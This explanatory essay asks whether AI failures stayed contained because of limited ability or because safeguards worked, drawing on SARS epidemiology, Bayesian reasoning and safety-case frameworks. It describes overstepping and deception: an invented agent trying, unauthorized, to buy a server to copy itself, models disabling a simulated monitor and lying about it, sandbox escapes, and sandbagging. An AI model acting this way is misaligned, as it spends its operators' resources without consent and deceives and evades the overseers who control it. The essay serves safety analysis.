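# Limited ability or working safeguards: why AI failures have stayed contained

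## What it means for an AI failure to be contained

A contained AI failure is a case in which an AI system acted against the intentions of its developer or user and the harm stayed small, or someone stopped it. Many such cases exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large international group of experts, describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, though it had no means of doing so. The review also describes laboratory tests in which models that were told to reach a goal at all costs disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about doing so.

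An AI failure can stay contained because safeguards worked or because the system lacked the skill, persistence or access to do more harm. A safeguard is anything people put in place to prevent, detect or stop harmful actions, such as filters, isolation, monitoring or human review. Often the system's own limits explain the mild outcome, which is then poor evidence that safeguards work, since the system never got far enough to test them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both explanations when it says that models showing behavior that could undermine human control "typically fail in basic ways or are detected." The damage is small in both cases, but a basic mistake gives very different grounds for confidence about next year's model than a working detector does.

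### An agent at a payment form

An invented example illustrates the difference. A company uses an AI agent to look after its software. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps instead of only answering in text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives developing software and making online purchases as examples of what agents do. The company has given its agent a web browser and a folder of files, one of which happens to contain company credit card details.

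Partway through a long job, an AI agent works out that a second copy of itself on another machine would help it finish. Nobody asked for a copy, and the company would not want one. The agent chooses a server on a cloud provider's website but gets stuck on the payment page, because it keeps entering the card's expiry date in the wrong format and never checks the corner of the page where the error message appears. After six tries it gives up and returns to its job. The next morning an engineer notices the attempts in the logs, confirms that no server exists, and files the incident as "contained".

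Everything the engineer wrote is true, but no safeguard contributed to the outcome. No filter blocked the provider's website, no monitoring program raised an alarm, and no manager had to approve the payment. The logs can't show how good the company's monitoring is, because they would look the same if it were superb or didn't exist.

Real models have failed at a similar point. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks that cloud providers require.

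Public records rarely show the cause of such a failure. Ezell and colleagues use definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people, property, rights, infrastructure or the environment, and an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The server episode would count as a hazard at most, regardless of what ended it. Incident databases also depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In the server case, that text might show whether the agent gave up on the form or decided against the plan.

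### Four things that can end an attempt

Small changes to the story produce the same entry in the engineer's file for quite different reasons.

| What ended the attempt | Meaning | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not have completed the harmful action even if nothing had tried to stop it. | The agent cannot fill in the payment form. |
| Safeguard | Something people put in place prevented, detected or stopped the action. | The company's network blocks the provider's website. |
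| Disposition | The system tends to refrain from such actions, whether or not it could complete them. | The agent notes that nobody authorized a purchase and closes the page. |
| Circumstance | Luck, low stakes or a test that ran out kept the harm small. | The job's time limit expires while the agent is still choosing a server. |

Published frameworks for judging AI risk draw similar lines. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises AI companies to ask whether a model has the means to cause harm, whether it has a motive, and whether access controls and monitoring leave it an opportunity. A lack of means is what the table calls inability, motive is a matter of disposition, and opportunity depends largely on safeguards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, uses just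 two conditions, that the model attempts the harmful action and that the attempt succeeds. Neither framework includes circumstance, because both assess future risk and no company can plan on luck, but an explanation of a past incident has to allow for it.

Disposition is the hardest of the four to establish, because an agent that did nothing harmful may have done very little. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. It set tasks whose danger an agent could recognize only by combining information from different screens, and paired these tasks with harmless versions. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, carried out the harmful action only 0.2% of the time, but in 93% of the runs it looped until it ran out of steps, so its low rate reflects unfinished work rather than refusal. Three of the five proprietary models in the comparison owed their low rates partly to inaction. They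 finished between 24.2% and 65.5% of the harmless versions, while the open-weight and flagship models finished more than 90%.

Some testers now directly examine what models are disposed to do. A sandbox is a computing environment that its builders try to seal off from other systems and the internet. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) placed Anthropic's models in deliberately weakened sandboxes to learn whether a model that can get out will do so.

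### Several causes at once

The table makes the four explanations look exclusive, but real cases mix them. Suppose the company's bank sends an alert about any unfamiliar purchase. The agent fails at the form, so the alert never goes off. The alert may work very well, but the engineer cannot count this episode as a success for it.

Now suppose that the agent fills in the form correctly, and the provider then asks for a photograph of an identity document and a short live video. The agent can supply neither, so the attempt fails. The check is a safeguard against fraudsters, but it stopped this agent only because the agent could not fake the photograph and video or persuade a person to provide them. A more skilled agent might pass the same check. Many safeguards stop only systems below some level of ability, and stopping a weak system does not show what that level is.

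Formal safety work also mixes claims about limited ability with assumptions about safeguards. Google DeepMind published an argument that its models lacked the abilities they would need for harmful scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. One premise was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred that an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The argument is therefore that the models cannot evade a certain level of oversight, and it fails if the actual oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the premise had little support. The reviewers looked for formal threat modeling, worked examples, case studies or empirical evidence and found only a short paragraph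 of assertion.

Persistence is another mixed case. The agent in the example stopped after six tries. If it had been more persistent, it might have tried sixty formats, and one of them would probably have been right. It stopped because of both weak skill and a weak inclination to continue. A developer could undo that protection by training the next version to be more persistent on ordinary work, as customers would like, without considering the effect on servers.

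Access is also hard to classify. The missing card details would be a safeguard if the company had deliberately kept them from the agent, but if nobody had ever had a reason to share them, the agent would only lack the means until someone put the card in the folder for convenience. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds that arguments from missing access become hard to sustain as systems approach real autonomy, because a highly autonomous system could obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic has already stopped relying on missing access alone. It wrote that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under consideration, and that limited access could not by itself rule out any of the routes to harm.

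### Why the cause matters

AI companies have relied heavily on inability when arguing that their models are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and an inability argument is a safety case based on the system being unable to cause the harm in question. For such an argument, *Safety Cases* (2024) requires the system to be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer released it openly and removed every restriction. To test this, a red team (testers who play the attacker) works out strategies for causing harm and devises tasks that a system would have to manage before it could carry out those strategies. The developer then has to show that the system fails those tasks even after training aimed at making it succeed. Six failed attempts at one form fall far short of this standard, because they show only that the agent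 did not succeed that night, when no one was trying to bring out its best performance.

In 2024 *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* described inability as the main support for developers' claims that their systems could not cause catastrophe. Inability was still important in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, where two of the three key claims about Claude Opus 4 were that it was unreliable on highly complex tasks and poor at deception on them. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, the central claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Many of the other claims depend on it because they treat the absence of observed harm as a sign that the risk is low, which is a sound inference only while models are not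 capable enough to hide harmful behavior.

Inability is an unusual protection because it weakens as systems improve, even if nobody removes it. The inability margin is the gap between what a system can do and what serious harm would require if no safeguard worked. This gap is wide for the company's agent, which would still have to copy its own files to the server after paying for it, get them running and keep up the payments. But if the company replaced the model a year later with a better one that could get past the form, it would lose the only thing that stopped the first attempt, even if it changed nothing else.

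The margin also narrows when an agent has more autonomy, meaning that it works for longer, or with more access, without a person approving its steps. With a weekend instead of an hour, even the old model might have got past the form by trial and error.

Delaney and colleagues expect the same of safety arguments in general. They consider arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm "the most likely to erode over time." *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats inability as a natural starting point that developers will have to abandon if capabilities keep accelerating. They would then have to argue, for instance, that control measures would stop a capable model. The break-ins of July 2026 seem to have resulted from a similar growth in capability. That month, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test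 had left their sandboxes and hacked outside companies. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security specialist Joshua Saxe said that OpenAI's kind of testing had been normal for years but the models' capability had changed.

Anthropic described the problem in its own practices three months before those disclosures. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant risk "for a model at this capability level" but that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. Although Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, it rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, because the new model was more capable and worked more autonomously.

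Greater ability does not make every kind of failure worse. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compared agents on 20 tasks and found that the more capable models did damage on fewer of them. The models also differed in their training and their makers, so this is only a correlation. On one task, a frontier model still did damage in 5 of 32 runs, although it completed the task properly in the other 27. Skill plausibly does reduce clumsy accidents, but the inability margin concerns harms that require skill, such as keeping an unauthorized copy running while people try to shut it down, and greater skill makes those harms easier to cause.

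Limited ability is a real protection while it lasts. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. It added that today's systems do use their limited abilities against human control in certain scenarios. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They warn that a weak rating at one level of capability does not limit what may be true at a higher one.

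*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that laboratory cases of AI systems trying to escape met with "a collective shrug", perhaps in part because they had all happened "in the least worrying way possible." Calm was a fair response if working safeguards stopped those attempts, but if the systems merely lacked the ability to escape, it was justified only for those systems.

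Incident records alone cannot show how much of the good outcome is due to limited ability and how much to safeguards, but other evidence can help. Epidemiologists faced a similar problem after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and their studies separate the effects of control measures from those of the virus's own properties. Probability theory can show how much a mild outcome should raise confidence in safeguards. Tests with the safeguards removed measure ability directly, and trends in task length, autonomy and access indicate how fast the safety margin is shrinking. Case reports from 2023 to 2026 describe real failures, though their documentation has gaps. Replay tests come closest to an answer, because researchers re-run a recorded incident, or a copy of it, with one condition changed. For example, they might give a better model the same job at the same company, with the same card in the folder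 and the same payment form.

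## Outbreak studies: why SARS could be contained

Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. In the first half of 2003 it spread from China to more than two dozen countries and then stopped, although doctors had no vaccine or effective drug. *Understanding COVID-19*, an overview of the coronavirus behind the later pandemic, reports 8,098 SARS cases in 29 countries and a mortality rate of about 9.6%. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) puts the deaths at around 800, while COVID-19 killed millions.

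As with a contained AI failure, the precautions may have stopped SARS, or the virus may have been easy to stop. Epidemiologists are well placed to tell which, because they measured how SARS spread and later watched a related virus spread despite similar measures.

### How the outbreak ended

In *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*, Bell (2004) reviewed the literature and surveyed a working group of the World Health Organization (WHO) to learn which measures had worked. Bell mainly credits traditional public health measures, namely finding and isolating the sick, quarantining their close contacts, and tightening infection control in hospitals and homes. In Singapore, the sooner patients were isolated after their first symptoms, the fewer people they infected. Governments therefore tried to shorten that interval. Some urged everyone in affected areas to take their temperature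 at least once a day, and opened hotlines and clinics for people with fever.

Most contacts spent their quarantine at home, and several countries used neighborhood groups, police or video cameras to monitor them. The authorities quarantined widely, and few of the contacts turned out to have SARS: 0.22% in Taiwan, 2.7% in Hong Kong, and between 3.8% and 6.3% in Beijing.

Other measures had little or no detectable effect. Infrared scanners took the temperature of about 35.7 million travelers entering Canada, mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, and detected no cases of SARS. Health questionnaires from 45.4 million arrivals found four. Taiwan also quarantined arrivals from affected areas, and 21 of them turned out to have suspected or probable SARS that the scanners had missed. Screening missed cases partly because many infected travelers were still well when they arrived. In a worldwide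 survey of 72 imported cases, 42 developed symptoms only after entry. An official in a city with airport scanners and no epidemic could easily have credited the scanners. Bell acknowledges that screening may have discouraged sick people from traveling, but nobody measured this effect.

The response as a whole did matter. According to Bell, a SARS patient in a susceptible community infected about two to four others on average, and an outbreak spreading at that rate keeps growing until something interrupts it. The same measures also ended a smaller outbreak in 2004, which began with a laboratory infection.

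### The model of Fraser and colleagues

In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) built a mathematical model to find out whether the measures that worked against SARS would work against another disease. The model describes a disease with three quantities.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no control measures are in place. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

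The generation time is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If two diseases have the same R0 but one has half the generation time, its cases double in half the time.

The third quantity, θ (theta), is the share of transmission that comes from people who have not yet developed symptoms or never do. The calculation uses two curves. The first shows how infectious a person is over the course of an infection, and the area under it is R0. The second gives the probability at each moment that the person still has no symptoms. The area under the product of the two curves is the part of R0 that isolating sick people cannot prevent, and θ is that part divided by R0.

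Isolation works only on the rest. If isolation prevents a fraction e of the transmission from people with symptoms, each case infects on average

R = R0 × [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − e)]

other people. The first term in the brackets is transmission without symptoms, and the second is transmission from sick people that leaks past isolation. Even perfect isolation (e = 1) leaves R0 × θ. Isolation alone can therefore end an outbreak only if θ is smaller than 1/R0, which means that each person infects fewer than one other before falling ill.

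Fraser and colleagues then estimated R0 and θ for four infections from published studies.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Prediction of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | below 11% | Effective isolation of sick people is enough. |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | Isolation needs the help of contact tracing, and the two together are enough. |
| Pandemic influenza | at most 21 | 30 to 50% | Control is very difficult even with 90% quarantine and contact tracing. |
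| HIV | above 1, at most about 5 | above 80% | Isolation and tracing would have done little early in the pandemic. |

The ranking does not follow R0. Smallpox spreads more readily than SARS or HIV, yet the model predicts that health workers can stop it, because most transmission happens after the rash appears. HIV has a moderate R0 but is much harder to stop, because people pass it on for years before they are ill.

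Some of these figures rest on thin data. The upper limit for influenza comes from a 1978 outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and part of the θ estimate comes from an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory. The SARS estimate is better supported. Viral load peaked five to ten days after patients fell ill, and Fraser and colleagues found θ to be less than 11% even with the assumptions that would make it as large as possible. They set no lower limit because no one had confirmed a case of transmission before symptoms. *Epidemic Models of Contact Tracing* (Kwok, Tang and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found a significant amount of SARS transmission without symptoms, but of the seven models it reviews, the three with a numerical range for this share put it at 11% or less.

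Contact tracing helps because it can isolate people before they fall ill. How fast tracers must work depends heavily on the disease. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek, 2006) showed this with a model in which each case infects 1.5 others before detection. In the model, tracers could stop the spread of SARS by finding fewer than a third of all contacts, provided each step of tracing took less than about three days. Tracing barely worked against influenza even with no delay, and it failed once the delay reached about half a day.

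### The same isolation against two viruses

Two hypothetical viruses that differ only in θ show how the formula works. Both have an R0 of 3, and in both cases the health service prevents 80% of transmission from people with symptoms.

With θ = 0.10, each case infects 3 × [0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20] = 0.84 others, and the outbreak dies out. With θ = 0.45, each case infects 3 × [0.45 + 0.55 × 0.20] = 1.68 others, and the outbreak grows. Starting from 100 cases, the first outbreak has about 17 cases in its tenth generation, while the second has nearly 18,000. Better hospitals could not stop the second outbreak, since even perfect isolation would leave R at 3 × 0.45 = 1.35.

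Without isolation, a low θ gives no protection, and both viruses spread with an R of 3. Isolation cuts transmission by 72% for the first virus and by 44% for the second, although the doctors do the same work in both places. It is therefore pointless to ask what percentage of the first success is due to the doctors and what percentage to the virus. The first outbreak is shrinking, but it would grow if the doctors stopped isolating patients, which would return R to 3, or if θ rose to 0.45, which would raise R to 1.68.

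Published estimates give a similar contrast. The table shows the formula's results for the SARS figures of Fraser and colleagues and for two sets of figures for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

| Inputs | R0 | θ | R with 80% isolation | R with perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, low θ | 3 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Invented, high θ | 3 | 0.45 | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| SARS, most favorable estimates | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
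| SARS, least favorable estimates | 4 | 0.11 | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| SARS-CoV-2, early 2020 estimates | 2.0 | 0.62 | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| SARS-CoV-2, later estimates | 2.66 | 0.59 | 1.79 | 1.57 |

Even SARS was not trivial to contain. At the top of its estimated range, 80% isolation alone would have fallen short, and health workers would have needed contact tracing or better isolation to bring R below 1. Enough effort could still contain SARS, whereas no amount of isolating sick people would have been enough for SARS-CoV-2.

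### The harder virus of 2020

The early 2020 figures come from Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*. They collected 40 pairs of patients in which one had very probably infected the other, and used the dates of symptoms and exposure to estimate how often transmission happened before the infecting patient had symptoms. Their full model also includes infection from people who never develop symptoms and from contaminated surroundings. In that model, people who have not yet developed symptoms account for 0.9 new infections per case, which is almost enough to sustain an epidemic even if people with symptoms infected no one. The corresponding figure for SARS was close to zero.

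The R0 of 2.0 in that study is at the bottom of the SARS range. *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19*, a pooled analysis of 81 articles, gives 2.66, which is also within that range. By these estimates, a person with COVID-19 did not infect more people than a person with SARS, but infected them earlier, before anyone had a reason to isolate the patient. COVID-19 also spread faster, with a generation time of about five days, while Bell gives a mean of eight to ten days between the onset of symptoms in successive SARS patients.

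Evidence about transmission without symptoms was weak at first. Savvides and Siegel (2020), in *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, reviewed 34 studies and found shortcomings in every kind of study. In one much-cited case, a businesswoman seemed to have infected colleagues in Germany while she was well, but she later recalled having had symptoms during the meetings. Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, varied their assumptions to account for the uncertainty. Their baseline estimate was that 59% of transmission came from people without symptoms. Most combinations of assumptions gave at least half, and a deliberately conservative one still gave more than 25%. With θ at 25% and an R0 of 2.66, isolation that is 80% effective leaves R at 1.06, so the outbreak would still grow slowly.

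Fraser and colleagues argued in 2004 that θ might matter as much as R0. Koh, Wong and colleagues (2008), in *Avian Influenza*, named the lack of contagion before symptoms as the major reason SARS was contained quickly, and warned that isolating cases would work less well against influenza. The pandemic coronavirus, which had a high θ, then escaped control by these methods. This is good support for the model, though the two outbreaks also differed in other ways. SARS patients were sicker on average, which made them easier to find, and the outbreaks began in different places and spread at different speeds.

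SARS-CoV-2 was harder to contain than SARS, but stronger measures could suppress it for a time. New cases in China fell from thousands a day to fewer than 150 a day between early March and late April 2020, and South Korea went from a peak of 909 a day to 8. These measures were much more burdensome than those used in 2003. China restricted movement on a large scale, and people there needed a phone app with a color code to enter public spaces.

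### Superspreading and luck

SARS spread unevenly, which an average such as R0 does not show. *Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003* (Shen et al., 2004) reconstructs a chain of 77 cases that began with a 62-year-old woman. She had been in hospital for two months with diabetes when she developed a fever, and her doctors treated her for possible tuberculosis. She died a week later. Of her 74 close contacts, 33 developed SARS. Across the whole chain, 66 of the 77 patients infected nobody, seven infected at most three people each, and four infected eight or more. Three of those four were in the hospital, which had not yet introduced isolation for SARS. The fourth was a young man who lived and worked among 45 close contacts, some at a crowded construction site. He infected 12 of the 45.

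A country could therefore import SARS and avoid an outbreak even without effective safeguards. If each imported case has the same 86% chance of infecting nobody as patients in the Beijing chain, there is about a 46% chance that five independent imported cases will infect nobody. The true chance without any safeguards was probably lower, because controls introduced late in the chain may have prevented some infections. Still, Shen and colleagues concluded that the absence of a superspreading event was "likely the dominant factor" in determining which countries avoided outbreaks, ahead of preparedness and prompt isolation.

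Transmission on flights was equally erratic. Bell describes a three-hour flight on which one sick passenger infected 22 of the 120 people on board, and a 90-minute flight on which four sick passengers infected one person out of 246.

Thompson and colleagues distinguish chance fade-out from control, because an outbreak can die out by luck without any public health measures. A health ministry that had seen three imported cases and no local spread had learned very little about its hospitals. A company whose AI agents have misbehaved three times without causing damage has similarly learned very little about its safeguards.

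### How far the comparison with AI holds

Isolation, quarantine and hospital precautions stopped SARS because infected people became visibly ill before they became very infectious. Officials in 2003 were right to conclude that these measures could stop SARS, but any who expected the same measures to stop the next coronavirus were wrong. They could not have discovered this mistake from a falling case count. They needed data on when patients became infectious.

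For AI, SARS is a precedent for the claim that a given set of safeguards is enough against a threat that is easy to contain. It doesn't support the claim that safeguards did nothing, because SARS would have kept spreading without them.

R0 roughly corresponds to what a system can accomplish when nothing interferes, e to the strength of the safeguards, and θ to the share of the harm that a system can do before anyone has a sign of trouble. The agent that could not complete a payment form had a low θ, since it left six failed attempts in the logs before it could have caused any damage. A more skilled agent would have left one ordinary-looking purchase. Greater ability thus narrows the inability margin and also removes the clumsy early mistakes that give people time to react.

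People can also lower θ. Fraser and colleagues point out that delays in isolating patients raise it, and in Hong Kong the wait for hospital admission shortened during the outbreak but remained two days or more. Thompson and colleagues add that mass testing can find infected people who feel well. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* (Boumans, 2021) makes the related point that R depends on laws, habits and social conditions as well as on the pathogen. In the same way, closer monitoring of an AI agent's steps could reveal trouble earlier without any change to the agent.

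The formula treats e as fixed, but safeguards can also weaken. Thompson and colleagues note that containment may become infeasible once there are more cases than testers and tracers can handle. Human review of AI agents has a similar limit, because a reviewer who can read every log from ten agents cannot do so for ten thousand.

The comparison with SARS is weakest for AI agents that can respond to safeguards. The SARS virus could not respond to hospitals isolating people with fever by spreading before the fever began. Variants that evade some defenses do arise, as when the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 largely escaped existing antibodies, but they come from random mutation and selection. An AI agent that finds a website blocked can look for another one within the same task, and models in laboratory tests have disabled a simulated monitoring system. An estimate of e from agents that never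 tried to get around a safeguard may therefore be far too high for agents that do.

AI systems also change by design, and within months. Pathogens become more transmissible as they adapt to people, but nobody is paid to speed this up. The measures used against SARS in 2003 worked again in 2004 because the virus was essentially the same. When a developer replaces its model, measurements from the old model may not apply to the new one.

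Epidemic control can also succeed despite some failures, which may not be true of AI safety. With θ at 0.10 and isolation at 80%, a fifth of the transmission from sick people still occurs, but the outbreak ends because each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The same reasoning could apply to harms that build up through spread, such as an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine. It does not apply when one successful attempt is enough to cause the harm, because the chance of at least one success over many attempts then matters more than the average.

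The last difference between outbreaks and AI failures is in what researchers can measure. Fraser and colleagues expected that epidemiologists could estimate R0 and θ from the first few hundred infections of a new disease. Nobody has comparable numbers for AI systems, and public incident records are too sparse to provide them. But researchers can rerun a copy of an AI incident with a different model, whereas no one can rerun the 2003 outbreak in the same hospitals with a different virus.

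## Theory: what a contained failure can prove

The SARS formula combined a property of the virus with the strength of the isolation. A simpler product does the same for AI systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions:

expected harms = N × a × (1 − s)

N is the number of harmful attempts, and a is the chance that an attempt is able, meaning that it would cause harm if nothing tried to stop it. Safeguards stop a share s of able attempts and miss the remaining 1 − s. Disposition affects N, inability keeps a low, and safeguards raise s. Luck has no symbol because it only makes the actual number of harms differ from the expected number.

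Suppose that weak safeguards stop 50% of able attempts and strong ones stop 99%. The table gives the expected harms from 1,000 attempts.

| | a = 1% | a = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards (s = 50%) | 5 | 250 |
| Strong safeguards (s = 99%) | 0.1 | 5 |

A company with clumsy agents and weak safeguards should expect five harms, the same number as a company with skilled agents and strong safeguards. An auditor who only counts harms cannot tell the two apart. If the first company upgrades to skilled agents and changes nothing else, it should expect 250 harms.

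### Twenty contained failures

Bayes' rule determines how far a record should change someone's mind about the safeguards. The odds that the safeguards are strong rather than weak should be multiplied by the probability of the record if they are strong, divided by its probability if they are weak.

An attempt stays contained with probability 1 − a(1 − s). If a is 1%, that is 0.9999 with strong safeguards and 0.995 with weak ones. The probability of twenty contained failures in a row is then 99.8% with strong safeguards and 90.5% with weak ones, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. After seeing them, an observer who began at even odds should be only about 52% confident that the safeguards are strong.

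If a is 50%, the same record is much more informative. Each attempt stays contained with probability 0.995 under the stronger safeguards and 0.75 under the weaker ones, so the probability of twenty contained failures in a row is 90.5% or 0.3%. That ratio of about 285 to 1 would move an observer who started at even odds to more than 99% confidence in the stronger safeguards. With the clumsy agents, it would take about 1,150 contained failures to reach the same confidence.

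Observers rarely know a, so they have to consider ability and safeguards together. Here is the probability of twenty contained failures out of twenty in each of the four situations:

| | a = 1% | a = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| Strong safeguards | 99.8% | 90.5% |

The record practically rules out weak safeguards combined with able agents, but it fits the other three situations well. An observer who initially considered all four equally likely should still put the chance that the safeguards are weak at about one in three. If the developer then installs a model with a = 50%, this observer should expect about 84 harms in the next 1,000 attempts. Almost all of that expected number comes from the possibility that the safeguards are weak.

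Knowing why each attempt failed is more useful than having a longer list of attempts. Only able attempts test the safeguards, and each one they stop favors "strong" safeguards over "weak" ones by 0.99 to 0.50, or about 2 to 1. If investigators can show that five of the twenty attempts were able and that safeguards stopped all five, the odds shift toward "strong" by a factor of about 30, but if they show that none was able, the odds stay the same.

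The calculation assumes that someone notices every harm. Attempts that succeed unnoticed never enter the record, so real records look cleaner than they should. The calculation also treats a and s as independent, although a more skilled agent is probably better at getting past safeguards. Suppose an upgrade raises a from 1% to 50% and thereby lowers s from 99% to 90%. Expected harms per 1,000 attempts rise from 0.1 to 50, but they would rise only to 5 if s stayed at 99%.

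### Measuring ability and safeguards separately

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a and s separately. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, proposed this for misuse, where a person asks a model for help with something dangerous. Testers first examine a version of the model that refuses nothing, to learn what it can do, and then the version customers get, to learn whether its safeguards hold.

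The two results combine in four ways, much like the four situations above. A model with no dangerous capabilities and weak refusals may still be safe to release, but it is a sign that the developer needs better safeguards before the next model. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be safe behind a restricted service, but its developer must then make sure that nobody can steal the model or remove its refusals.

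Both tests may understate the danger, because testers cannot be certain that they have drawn out everything a model can do, and they cannot try every trick for getting around a refusal. Refusals also cover only part of what matters for an agent that acts on its own, since it may start a harmful action that nobody requested. Still, the two tests together can distinguish limited ability from working safeguards, which a list of incidents cannot do. In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that AI companies rarely tested both versions.

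### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Developers need to argue that their systems will be safe in the future, and a safety case sets out that argument in full. The method comes from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, adapts it to advanced AI, sorts the possible arguments into four types, and illustrates them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

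| Type | Claim about the AI system | The robber | In the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. | The robber is an infant. | a is close to zero. |
| Control | It could not cause the harm given the measures that restrict it. | The robber is in jail. | a × (1 − s) is close to zero. |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. | The robber does not steal. | N is close to zero. |
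| Deference | Credible AI advisors judge it to be safe. | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure. | The advisors estimate the product. |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as systems grew more powerful. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities, the usual basis for an inability argument, as strong in practicality and in the confidence they can give. But they rated them weak in scalability, because a system that could do half the intellectual work in a large economy could probably also do some of the dangerous things on the list, such as earning enough money to keep copies of itself running.

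Safety cases often need far more confidence than an incident record can supply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches one that aims to show the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence from a clean record alone would take about 30 million years of operation. Twenty clean attempts rule out, at the same confidence, only a harm rate above roughly 14% per attempt. The rest of the confidence has to come from an argument about why the system could not or would not cause such harm.

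For inability, that argument should include a margin. *Safety Cases* recommends testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task to see how far they are from completing the full version. If a model cannot complete even the easy steps, a modest improvement after release is unlikely to make it dangerous. That conclusion doesn't hold for a model that fails only at the last step, even though it also scores zero on the full task.

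### From a top claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. The template starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

The safety case's top claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it, one about conventional attacks and one about new kinds of attack that AI might make possible. Nobody can list attacks that do not yet exist, so the second claim depends on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

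For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest routes to serious harm, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The developer then turns each risk model into proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The developer also needs a threshold score. In the example, the AI must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, so someone has to measure how non-experts and apprentices perform without it.

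The template's argument rests on the test results and the evidence that the tests were good enough. A low score supports the claim only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. The template therefore asks for repeated rounds of better prompts, added tools and further training on the task, until more effort brings little improvement. It also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of this.

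The template lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. Several of them bear directly on the inability margin:

- Users may improve a model after release with better tools and software, and they may keep the improvements secret. A developer can allow for this only by setting the threshold conservatively. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests a buffer equal to a year of expected improvement, after which the developer must write a new safety case.
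- A well-funded attacker, such as a state, may have better training data than the testers and so get more out of the same model.
- Commercial pressure may lead a developer to choose tasks that its model does badly.
- Harm from a new kind of attack may come faster than monitoring can detect it, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

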